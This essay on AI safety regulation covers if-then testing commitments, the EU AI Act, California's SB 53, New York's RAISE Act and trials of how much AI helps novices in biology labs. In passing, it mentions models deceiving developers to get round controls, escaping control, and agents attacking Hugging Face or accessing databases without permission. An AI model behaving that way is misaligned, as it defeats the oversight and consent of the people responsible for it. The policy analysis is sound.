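The choice of baseline can also hide a growing danger. If every new model raises an attacker's success rate by two points over the previous one, each release looks harmless, but after ten releases the rate has risen by 20 points. A regulator who compares each model only with the previous one would never find a reason to act. It would make more sense to compare each model with what people could do on a fixed date, or with what they can do without any advanced model. That comparison would show how dangerous the technology has become, though not whether restricting one more model would help.

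The objection from open-weight models is also partly an argument about marginal risk. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, withholding the original achieves little. Before then, the newest closed model probably adds the most risk, so the case for restricting it is strongest in the first months after its release and weakens as other models catch up.

A high score without a baseline is poor grounds for taking a model away from its users, but the proper response is to demand a better test rather than wait for harm. A good uplift trial measures the risk a model adds better than incident records do.

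### Learning by trial and error

A fundamental argument for waiting comes from *Searching for Safety* (1988), by Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley. Its chapter *Anticipation Versus Resilience* distinguishes two strategies. Anticipation is a central authority's effort to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage. Resilience is the capacity to cope with dangers after they appear and to learn from them. Banning a drug is anticipation, while an industry that can quickly develop drugs for new diseases provides resilience.

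Wildavsky thought governments relied far too much on anticipation. In the extreme, they demanded what he called "trial without error", meaning that nobody may try anything until they can guarantee the result. In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review of the book, Short (1990) sets out the three ideas behind his objection. First, nobody can be certain about the effects of a new technology. Second, the same things produce both safety and harm, so banning them to prevent the harm also removes the safety. Third, a system stays stable only if its parts take risks, because parts that never meet danger do not learn to handle it.

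Wildavsky argued that anticipation works only if regulators know what will happen, when, how, and how much to do about it, and then do it. The British test of Mythos Preview fell far short of providing this knowledge, since it could not show who would attack, when, or which countermeasure would work best. For such cases, Wildavsky recommended building resources that help against almost any danger. In an Econlib article, he and his son Adam include wealth, knowledge, energy, communication and organisational capacity among these resources.

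He emphasized wealth in particular. The article cites an estimate that, for a 45-year-old man in manufacturing, a 15% rise in income reduces risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. If AI makes societies much richer, holding it back could lead to more deaths even if no particular cure is lost. In *Searching for Safety*, a friendly 1988 review published by the Cato Institute, Martin Katzman accepted that richer societies are safer on average but doubted that each extra increase in wealth adds safety. He noted that people in Utah lived much longer than people in richer Nevada.

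Computer security seems made for Wildavsky's theory. Somebody finds a flaw, its maker repairs it, and the next attacker has to try something else.

But people can learn from an error only if they survive it, as Wildavsky knew. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) imagined a society so precarious that "the slightest error could ramify throughout the system to cause catastrophe", and wrote that it would need "to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover". They were partly describing how people behave when they lose confidence in their institutions and did not necessarily share the fear, but the logic holds either way. A year later, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky (1979) defended learning from mistakes in *Trial Without Error* but still wanted protection against the likeliest or most dangerous evils.

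So the theory itself implies different policies for different harms. A company can learn from losing data, but an engineered pandemic might kill millions before anyone learned from it. An attack on shared infrastructure lies in between, and much depends on whether failures stay separate. Short stresses that backups work only if they do not all fail together. If many organisations run the same software or rely on the same few AI models, one error may hit all of them at once. Wildavsky had a related worry about energy, and said he would want to limit nuclear power if it ever threatened to dominate the industry.

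Short also objected that benefits and errors often fall on different people, which is a problem for the case for waiting. A hospital patient whose operation is cancelled after a cyberattack never agreed to bear the risk of waiting, and may benefit little from the lesson. Short added that people find many hazards through scientific study and careful monitoring, without waiting for accidents.

A controlled evaluation is a form of trial and error in which the model attacks a simulated network and nobody gets hurt. Wildavsky wrote that "one must sample the unknown in small doses", and testing a model on a cyber range before a staged release does roughly that. His argument is therefore a good reason not to ban models because of speculation, but also a reason to test them.

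### Law that starts from harm

Some legal scholars want AI law to "follow the harm", which means using the harms AI can cause to decide what the law protects. This differs from waiting for harm because a duty can apply before anyone gets hurt. *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, an October 2026 article by a legal scholar in Homeland Security News Wire, begins with the interests in privacy, autonomy, equality and safety that AI can damage. The law would then place duties on whoever threatens those interests, whatever technology they use. Its examples include the Hugging Face attack and the death of a 14-year-old boy who had used a role-playing chatbot heavily.

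Ordinary negligence law already works this way, because a company's liability depends on whether it took reasonable care against a risk. A Lawfare article in favour of applying negligence law to AI developers notes that SB 1047 contained the same duty. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues for a stricter rule, modelled on the law for people who use dynamite or keep a tiger, who must pay for the foreseeable harm these cause even if they were careful. Tech Policy Press' *First Do No Harm* proposes that developers test their products thoroughly and deal with likely harms before release, and that those who followed the best current practice be protected from claims over harms they had not anticipated. It accepts that some products would arrive later or not at all.

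Wildavsky would have disliked the stricter proposals. According to Short, he thought that tort law was once a flexible way to respond to individual injuries, but that strict liability had turned it into another form of anticipation.

Others would regulate the uses of AI but not the makers of models. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2024), argued that a model's creator cannot prevent every misuse, just as a web browser's developer cannot. He said that if the law made creators liable, only large companies with well-funded legal teams could afford to build models. He wanted rules for high-risk uses in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. Such rules can make a hospital careful, but they do much less to stop a criminal from attacking it, since the criminal is already breaking the law and is hard to find.

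When legal duties depend on what harm was foreseeable, test results also become evidence of what a developer could foresee, which people who favour waiting may not expect. A developer that has seen its own model break into a simulated network will struggle to convince a court that a real break-in was unforeseeable.

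## The case for compulsory testing with action tied to results

Supporters of early action and supporters of waiting disagree about what a government should do with a frightening test result. The middle position also addresses how the government gets that result. Its supporters want a law that makes developers test their models and report what they find, and they want to decide in advance how to respond to each possible result.

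People who disagree about the danger can often agree on a rule that requires protections once tests show a model has a dangerous capability. Someone who thinks AI models will never be able to take over a hospital's network loses little by accepting strict protections for any model that can, and someone who expects it next year gets the protections in time. Similarly, a town council can set the river level at which people must leave their homes without first agreeing on how much rain will fall next winter. This agreement depends on both sides trusting the tests. Someone who believes that cyber ranges exaggerate what models can do will expect false alarms, and has good reason to reject a rule based on those results.

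Deciding how to respond before the results are in also protects the decision from pressure. A company that has spent heavily on a model, and whose rivals are about to release theirs, will be tempted to explain away a bad result. Officials who have just read an alarming headline may be tempted to overreact.

### An if-then commitment, step by step

Here is how an if-then commitment for hacking might work. The example is hypothetical, though its test resembles the British institute's.

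1. The rule names a threat. A gang with no skilled hackers uses the model to break into hospital networks and shut them down for ransom.
2. It sets a capability threshold. The model counts as dangerous if it can start from a foothold in a small, weakly defended network and take over the rest without help. For the purposes of the rule, this means finishing a cyber range in at least 3 of 10 attempts.
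3. Outside testers run the test. They make ten attempts before release, with the model's safeguards switched off, and repeat them after any substantial change to the model.
4. A model that reaches the threshold needs a safeguard. The company may not offer it to the general public until it checks the identity of users who do security work, monitors for attacks, and shows that testers with two weeks to try could not find a jailbreak (a way round these protections). Hospitals and software makers can use the model in the meantime.
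5. Someone outside the company reviews the rule every six months. The threshold might have to fall if attackers find better tools to combine with the model. The safeguard might lapse once anyone can download an equally capable one.

The threshold in the second step is hard to choose. Suppose a model would finish the range 30% of the time in the long run. If the attempts are independent, it will still score below 3 out of 10 in about 38% of tests and so avoid triggering the safeguard. Lowering the threshold to a single success would catch it about 97% of the time, but a much weaker model, with a long-run success rate of only 5%, would then trigger the safeguard in about 40% of tests. More attempts would reduce both errors but make testing more expensive. The right threshold depends on whether a false alarm or a missed danger would do more damage, which testers cannot determine by running more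 tests. OpenAI and Anthropic chose to risk false alarms when they added their precautionary safeguards in 2025.

### Laws that produce evidence

An if-then rule needs test results that people on both sides trust, and AI policy has few settled standards for deciding which results to trust. Evidence in health policy usually means randomised trials or observational data, while economic policy also accepts theory and forecasts. Health officials have formal systems for grading how far to trust a set of studies, but no equivalent exists for AI evaluations. A credible result should at least come with details of who paid the testers, how much time and access they had, and whether they were free to publish unfavourable findings.

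*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) presents the analysis that Governor Newsom was arranging when he vetoed SB 1047. It draws on a broad range of evidence, including empirical research, history, modelling and simulation. By that standard, an attack on a simulated network counts as evidence even if nobody has attacked a real one. The report's motto is "trust but verify". Developers know the most about their models, so the law can let them design the precautions as long as outsiders can check their work.

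Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals for laws that produce evidence. The first is that each government, or a group of them, should have a body that studies AI risks and evaluates models. Nine goals concern documentation. Developers would register their most capable models, including those they use only internally, and describe what the models are for. They would assess the risks and have an independent party do so too. They would also document their security, computing resources, monitoring after release, procedures for shutting a model down, and plans for reducing risks. Two goals concern accountability and would make these documents available and let courts compare a defendant's documents with its competitors'. The remaining three are labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers, and incident reporting.

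The comparison in court is the most interesting of these because it would counter the usual legal advice to keep dangers off paper. If a court could compare a company's sparse safety records with a rival's more extensive ones, the company would have a reason to match the best practice in the industry. Casper and colleagues found no such rule in the seven jurisdictions they compared in February 2025. The EU fully met nine of the 15 goals, and the United States met one, by having an institute.

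None of the 15 goals ties a particular protection to a particular result, so they supply only the first half of the middle position. Bommasani and colleagues, whom Casper and colleagues criticise, came closer to the second half, which ties action to results. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), they wanted strong evidence before any policy that would be hard to reverse, but they also asked for a blueprint of policy responses to different conditions in society. Casper and colleagues fairly object that this blueprint is too vague for anyone to know when it is finished. Publishing a list of thresholds and safeguards would be one way to make it definite.

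### How far the law follows this design

| Law | What a bad test result obliges the developer to do | What it lets the government do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, with enforcement since August 2026 | Reduce the risk. Signatories of the code must also hold the model back if the risk fails their own criteria | Run its own tests, require safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall, and impose fines |
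| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Do what its own published framework promises, and summarise the result publicly on release | Sue if the developer breaks its framework or fails to publish, but not stop a release |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | The same as in California | Sue for larger sums after a first violation, but not stop a release over a test result |
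| California's auditor laws, signed in September 2026 | Nothing, since audits are voluntary | Act against bad auditors, while courts may take an audit into account |

#### The EU AI Act

The EU's law comes closest to the full design. It selects models by capability rather than harm, and uses computing power as a proxy because capability is hard to measure. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), this threshold covered all the leading models at the time, and it may change. A developer can contest the classification, and the European Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold.

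The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, assess and reduce any systemic risks, secure the models, and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't specify a safeguard for each test result, though the code of practice goes further towards doing so. Georgetown University's CSET, a research centre on security and technology, considers the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

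Under the code, a company defines tiers of risk in terms of capabilities and says in advance how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards, or restrict, withhold or withdraw the model, and then assess the risk again. This is an if-then commitment, although the company writes much of it.

The European Commission's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) is only mildly precautionary overall, but one clause is fairly demanding. Signatories recognise that they will often need measures at least as good as the state of the art, unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. A company that wants to use a less advanced measure therefore has to show that it is sufficient. Signatories also agree to evaluate models throughout their life and to keep checking that the safeguards work, so passing a test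 once before release is not enough.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents. If those are insufficient, or if its panel of scientists warns of a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can call for safeguards. It can also call for the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act calls these demands "requests", but a developer that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

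So the Commission could take a model off the European market because of a test result, before the model has hurt anyone. But no particular result obliges the Commission to act, whereas the developer's response is partly fixed in advance.

#### California's SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law's text, listed in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), follows the steps of an if-then commitment quite closely. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests for those capabilities, applies protections according to the results, and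 reviews those protections before release.

The state specifies none of these steps. Suppose a test shows that a model can take over a corporate network. If the developer's framework requires strict monitoring for such a model, the developer must provide it or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. If the framework requires no action in response to the result, the developer must only publish a summary of its risk assessment when it releases the model. For models it uses internally, it sends summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

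A developer can also rewrite its framework after seeing the result, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This is the law's largest departure from the if-then idea, which is meant to make people commit to a response before they know how burdensome it will be. The duty to justify the change publicly and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk somewhat discourage such rewrites but don't prevent them.

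The definition of catastrophic risk also matters. It requires a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. (Anthropic's draft federal bill uses the same figures.) The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a model that escapes control, or a cyberattack or other serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight. The oversight condition may exclude attacks in which a hacker directs the model. In the intrusion reported in November 2025, people intervened at critical decisions, so a much larger attack of the same kind might not have counted.

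SB 53 partly addresses the concern about marginal risk. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that anyone could get in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the general kind of AI model that the law regulates. The law therefore compares a model's answers with what would be available in a world without foundation models, so a developer cannot excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that last year's model gave it too.

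SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but a bad test result does not count as one. Most of the incidents the law lists involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that shows an increased risk of catastrophe, and even this does not count if it happens in a test meant to bring out such behaviour. The law therefore bases urgent reports on harm and leaves test results to routine reports. The attack on Hugging Face did so little damage that it might not have had to be reported, unless the agents had also deceived OpenAI in this way.

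In *Trust but Verify*, a review for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) examine how California is implementing the law. They describe the law as an answer to the evidence dilemma because it produces information for later policies. They note that several hypothetical risks became documented ones in the year after it passed. For example, models exploited unknown software flaws and accessed outside databases without permission. They think California still needs to improve its capacity to evaluate models, ensure that it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

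According to the review, some basic choices will shape the system for years, including how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports. These choices matter a great deal under a law that lets developers decide what their frameworks contain, because a vague framework is easy to obey. The state's emergency office will publish its first summary of incidents in 2027 at the earliest, so outsiders have little basis yet for judging how much evidence the law has produced. The reviewers have ties to the organizations involved, since people who worked on or advised the project have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the emergency office.

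#### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature originally passed a stronger version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #57* (June 2025), it would have required developers to withhold any model that presented an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and to delay its release if evaluations showed such a risk. A bad test result would therefore have legally required a delay, though the word "unreasonable" left much room for argument about which results were bad enough.

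Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amended version in March 2026. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the two versions. The amendments removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and the requirement for a yearly independent audit. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Most of the amended version came from SB 53, often nearly word for word.

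New York kept or added a few stricter rules. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must file an ownership statement and help fund the office that supervises them. They may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement, but this bar on releases does not depend on the model's test results.

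The most useful addition may be the new office's power to make rules. Under the New York State Senate's text, the office can consider further reporting and publication requirements, which would let it ask for better evidence without a new statute. The text also requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each part of its framework, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. If the office enforces that wording, vague frameworks may be harder to defend in New York.

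#### California's auditor laws

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on independent checks of AI developers. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, said the state could not expect industry to "grade its own homework" (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

Her law, AB 1405, will require anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register from 2029. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the audited matter at the company within the past 12 months. They must keep records for at least ten years. In each report, they must include remedies for any deficiencies and state whether the company followed its own safety standards.

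The other law, SB 813, creates a higher tier of "independent verification organizations", which must show the state that they have expertise in assessing AI risks. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets them accept payment from the companies they assess, but not payment that depends on the outcome. It explicitly does not require developers to hire one to build or release a model. If an audit reveals a dangerous capability, nothing in SB 813 requires the company to fix it or empowers an official to intervene.

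An audit may matter more in court. If someone sues over harm from a model, the fact that the company had an audit to a recognised standard will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Under earlier versions of the bill, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves, private bodies would have certified models and withdrawn certificates from those that fell short, and courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. The final wording is weaker but safer, because a presumption would have protected companies based on tests that can miss dangers. An audit may also hurt a company's defence if the company commissioned it and then ignored its findings.

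Newsom evidently did not think this was enough. Nine days after signing, he issued an executive order that brought forward the deadline for the criteria for designating auditors to May 2027. It also called for recommendations by 16 November on placing auditors inside the leading companies, having them verify safety frameworks, creating a "kill switch" that the government could verify, and widening incident reports to cover loss of control. If California adopted both the framework verification and the kill switch, it would have something much closer to an if-then rule.

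### Are the thresholds guesses?

The legal thresholds are largely arbitrary. A model does not suddenly become dangerous when its training passes 10^25 or 10^26 operations, and 50 deaths is a round number. Computing power also becomes a worse measure of risk as developers learn to build equally capable models with less of it. SB 53 says that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need another law.

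Casper and colleagues answer that a crude threshold is good enough for a light duty such as registration, though not for a ban on release. This helps explain how Newsom could reject SB 1047 partly because it regulated by size and cost, then sign SB 53, which also relies on size but requires much less of any developer it wrongly covers.

The same reasoning suggests using two kinds of threshold. Officials can use computing power to decide who must test, because they can estimate it early and with little effort. They can then use the test results to decide who must add safeguards. The EU roughly does this. California does too, except that each company sets the second threshold for itself.

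Publishing a guess also makes it easier to correct. For example, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year from 2027 whether to update the law's definitions.

### Should companies write their own rules?

A law that punishes developers for breaking their promises gives them a reason to promise less. A careful company that sets a low threshold and misses a deadline could owe $1 million, while a careless rival with a high threshold and a vague framework would owe nothing. This objection is stronger than the complaint about guesses, because better science would not remove the incentive to promise less.

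There are still good reasons to leave the details to developers. They know their models best, and a statute with fixed tests would soon be out of date, as Amodei feared. Publication also lets journalists, customers and competitors see which developers have made weak promises. Casper and colleagues hope that such comparisons would produce a race to the top, especially if courts could make them too. This is plausible where customers care about the risk, as a bank might, but less plausible for biological weapons, because the victims would mostly not be customers.

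These are reasons to let companies choose the methods, but not to let them decide how much danger the public should bear. A government could set a minimum threshold and a minimum safeguard and leave the rest to developers. The EU's state-of-the-art clause moves in this direction, and New York's office could at least demand enough detail to expose a weak framework. Neither American state has set such a minimum.

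### Transparency stops nothing by itself

In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law lacks a systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group quotes Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough". The September laws only partly fix this, since a company with something to hide is unlikely to volunteer for an audit.

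One reply is that disclosure was never meant to be sufficient on its own. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes it as a way to gather the information that later policy will need. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. Published results can also help people who have no power over the developer. A hospital that learns what a new model can do to a weakly defended network can strengthen its own defenses.

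Critics on the other side fear that disclosure will lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that it might, but they point out that the contents of the documents would still have to persuade officials, and they doubt that a democracy should protect itself from such information. They also note that the leading developers had already committed to the most burdensome measures, such as risk assessments and staged releases. This suggests that requiring these measures by law would add little burden, but it would also add little protection until a company wanted to stop, which could easily happen with rivals racing to release their models.

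Timing is a bigger problem for the gradual approach. In 2026, the success rate of Anthropic's model on the British range doubled in about a month, while California gave itself until 2027 to decide who is qualified to audit such a model. If each round of evidence leads only to a law that requires more evidence, the gradual approach amounts to waiting. Its supporters can avoid this by writing the consequences into the same statute as the tests, as New York's legislature tried to do. No American state has yet done so, and when the federal government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, it used export controls written for other purposes.

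## What biology tests show about real-world misuse

AI models now outscore most virologists on questions about laboratory work. But making a biological weapon takes more than correct answers, so researchers have been testing how much a model helps a beginner who has to act on its answers. So far, models have helped beginners a lot on written tests but little, if at all, in the laboratory. The largest laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, however, so it is a poor guide to what models can do at the end of 2026.

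### Questions about laboratory work

The best-known benchmark is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, released in 2025. Its 322 questions describe practical problems in a virology laboratory, such as an experiment that has gone wrong, and leave out explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists four to ten statements. An answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones, so a random guess on a question with six statements has a one in 64 chance of being right.

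*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the leading model in 2025 scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own fields scored 22.1%. By May 2026 the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind. On the questions without images, the best of 13 such models scored 56.4% and experts scored 21.1%, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

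The virologists' low score is a reason for caution about all of these numbers, because they got nearly four in five questions wrong yet can do the work. Much of their skill is presumably tacit knowledge acquired through practice, such as recognising healthy cells by eye or keeping a sample free of contamination, and a written test measures little of it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark that uses raw data from routine experiments, partly because the tidy images in published papers may hide how ambiguous real results are.

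In an essay for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, Luca Righetti, who helped run the largest bench trial, explains that companies could once cite a model's poor results on biology benchmarks as evidence that it was safe. They lost that evidence when models began outscoring the experts. A high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous, but it means someone has to run a harder test.

### Beginners with a model to ask

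In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave eight sets of biology problems, including the VCT, to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. They had access to either several leading models from 2025 or only the internet.

Accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, or between three and four times as high. The headline figure of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is a ratio of odds, which are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. On the VCT, beginners scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, compared with 22.2% for the virologists. Beginners with models also beat the experts on two of the three other tests that had an expert score.

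Much of this gain came directly from the models. Four in five beginners who used models reported getting direct answers to key questions, and models working alone often did better than the beginners who consulted them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while beginners with models scored 25.3%. The trial had a comparison group, which benchmarks lack, but participants only had to get answers right on paper or a computer.

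Only ten of the trial's 57 participants took the written tests, alternating between working with and without models over two months. The other 47 did long computing tasks, usually one each. On a long virology design task, models did not raise the average score, which was 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this removed the models' main advantage, which was finding the right information. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and models sometimes refused to answer, so this result is weak evidence about whether models help.

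Nearly 90% of the participants with access to models gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards hardly reduce misuse in realistic situations. The result doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because some of the problems, including those in the VCT, contained nothing explicitly hazardous for a filter to block.

### Eight weeks at the bench

Earlier public trials of hands-on laboratory work had ten participants or fewer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models' safety filters were off.

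Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025, working on tasks that modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a low-risk virus that cannot replicate by itself. Their only training was in safety and, before they were assigned to groups, in how to use AI models in general. They received a goal and a list of materials, some of them irrelevant, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

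The main measure, which Hong and colleagues had registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%) and five people without (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, which means that if models made no difference, the group with models would do at least this well about three times in four. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, from the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the success rates task by task:

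| Task | With models | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Models seemed to help with parts of the work. The group that had them succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with models succeeded at that task, against 62.5% of those without (P = 0.025). Hong and colleagues also split the work into 22 steps and found the group with models ahead on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step must have passed the earlier ones, so the same few people can put a group ahead on many steps. In an analysis they devised after seeing the data, they combined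 all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

### What nine successes can rule out

Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models to finish, or roughly 14 and 31 people. Only nine people finished in total, so a few individuals could change the result. If three more people with models had finished, their group's rate would have been 9.1%, and the study would have been reported as showing that AI helped.

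The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting a beginner's chances by three-quarters or more than doubling them. Hong and colleagues calculated that, with so few successes in the internet group, a trial like theirs would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time. It would miss even a tripling about one time in four.

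The trial gave good evidence against the very large effect its designers had planned for, though it didn't show that models made no difference. The result was useful because benchmark scores had led many people to expect an effect that large.

The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. Finishing all three tasks was therefore still a long way from making a weapon. But a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks, recruit helpers, or get better at using the models. Two in five participants with models never uploaded a photograph of their work, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

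### Bad advice or lack of practice?

Beginners may have failed in the lab because they lacked practice, in which case a better model might not help them much. Another possible reason is that the models gave them bad advice, a problem newer models could remove.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues at SecureBio and the research institute RAND, looked for the answer in participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They concentrated on the DNA task. Before any hands-on work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list, which they could do entirely on a computer.

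Of the 60 people with AI models who requested materials, the original trial counted 56 as choosing correctly. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of those 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 33 used the right pieces in their final attempt, and 29 of them used a method that could work. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, a rate of 41%, about double the 21% implied by the original count.

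If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful at the bench. It also covers only one of the three core tasks. Still, lack of practice now looks like a much less complete explanation than it first did. Joe Torres, who co-led the original trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

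Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. SecureBio, which developed the VCT and helped write the computer-based trial, has some interest in this conclusion because it makes the benchmarks look more relevant. But the counts come from the participants' own notebooks, and they suggest that a trial of mid-2025 models may seriously understate how much current ones would help.

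### How surprised were the forecasters?

Before the bench results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was 12% success with the internet alone and 27% with models. The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. The superforecasters were closest, with medians of 8% and 16%, but they also greatly overestimated how much models would help.

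The same forecasters estimated the chance that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. When 65 of them answered again after seeing the results, their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 did not change them, and nine raised them. The forecasters had badly overestimated how useful the models were, but most changed their view of the danger little or not at all.

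Parry and colleagues also asked how a different result would change estimates of the outbreak risk. If a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% of people succeeded with models and 5% without, the median estimate would rise to 0.7%. A fivefold gain in beginners' success would therefore roughly double the perceived risk. This is a fairly weak link, but the question covered accidental releases as well as attacks, and helping beginners has less effect on the risk of a leak from a professional laboratory.

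Most forecasters did not expect a fivefold gain. They predicted that 7% of people with models would succeed if the test were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. These forecasts are somewhat doubtful because the forecasters may have overcorrected after one surprising result, and forecasters have tended to underestimate how fast models improve on benchmarks.

### Testing models before they are out of date

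Righetti's lessons from the trial, published by METR, start with timing. A company usually has a few days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, whereas the trial took eight weeks of lab work and more than a year of work by a team of four. Four leading models came out while it was running. Money was less of an obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million to create the VCT and $2.9 million for another biology benchmark, and adding another model to a trial is fairly cheap once the participants are in place. Righetti thinks the scarcest resource is people who can run such a large operation.

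Righetti proposes running bench trials about twice a year, each covering several models, to check what the quick benchmark results mean. Developers would still run the benchmarks on every new model. This only works if companies can tighten a model's safeguards after release when a later trial shows they need to. Righetti also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need, because good filters take months to develop.

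Developers have run quicker trials of their own. Anthropic tested how much its models helped beginners plan to acquire biological weapons. According to Zhang and colleagues, the gain it found was one reason it put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

A trial from late 2026 shows the limits of small studies. Before releasing its open-weight model Beam, Reflection AI compared it with Kimi K3, a Chinese model that people could already download. Twenty people without scientific training, ten using each model, had five hours to plan on paper how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. An expert then scored the plans. Nine of the ten plans made with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten made with Kimi K3. One person using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

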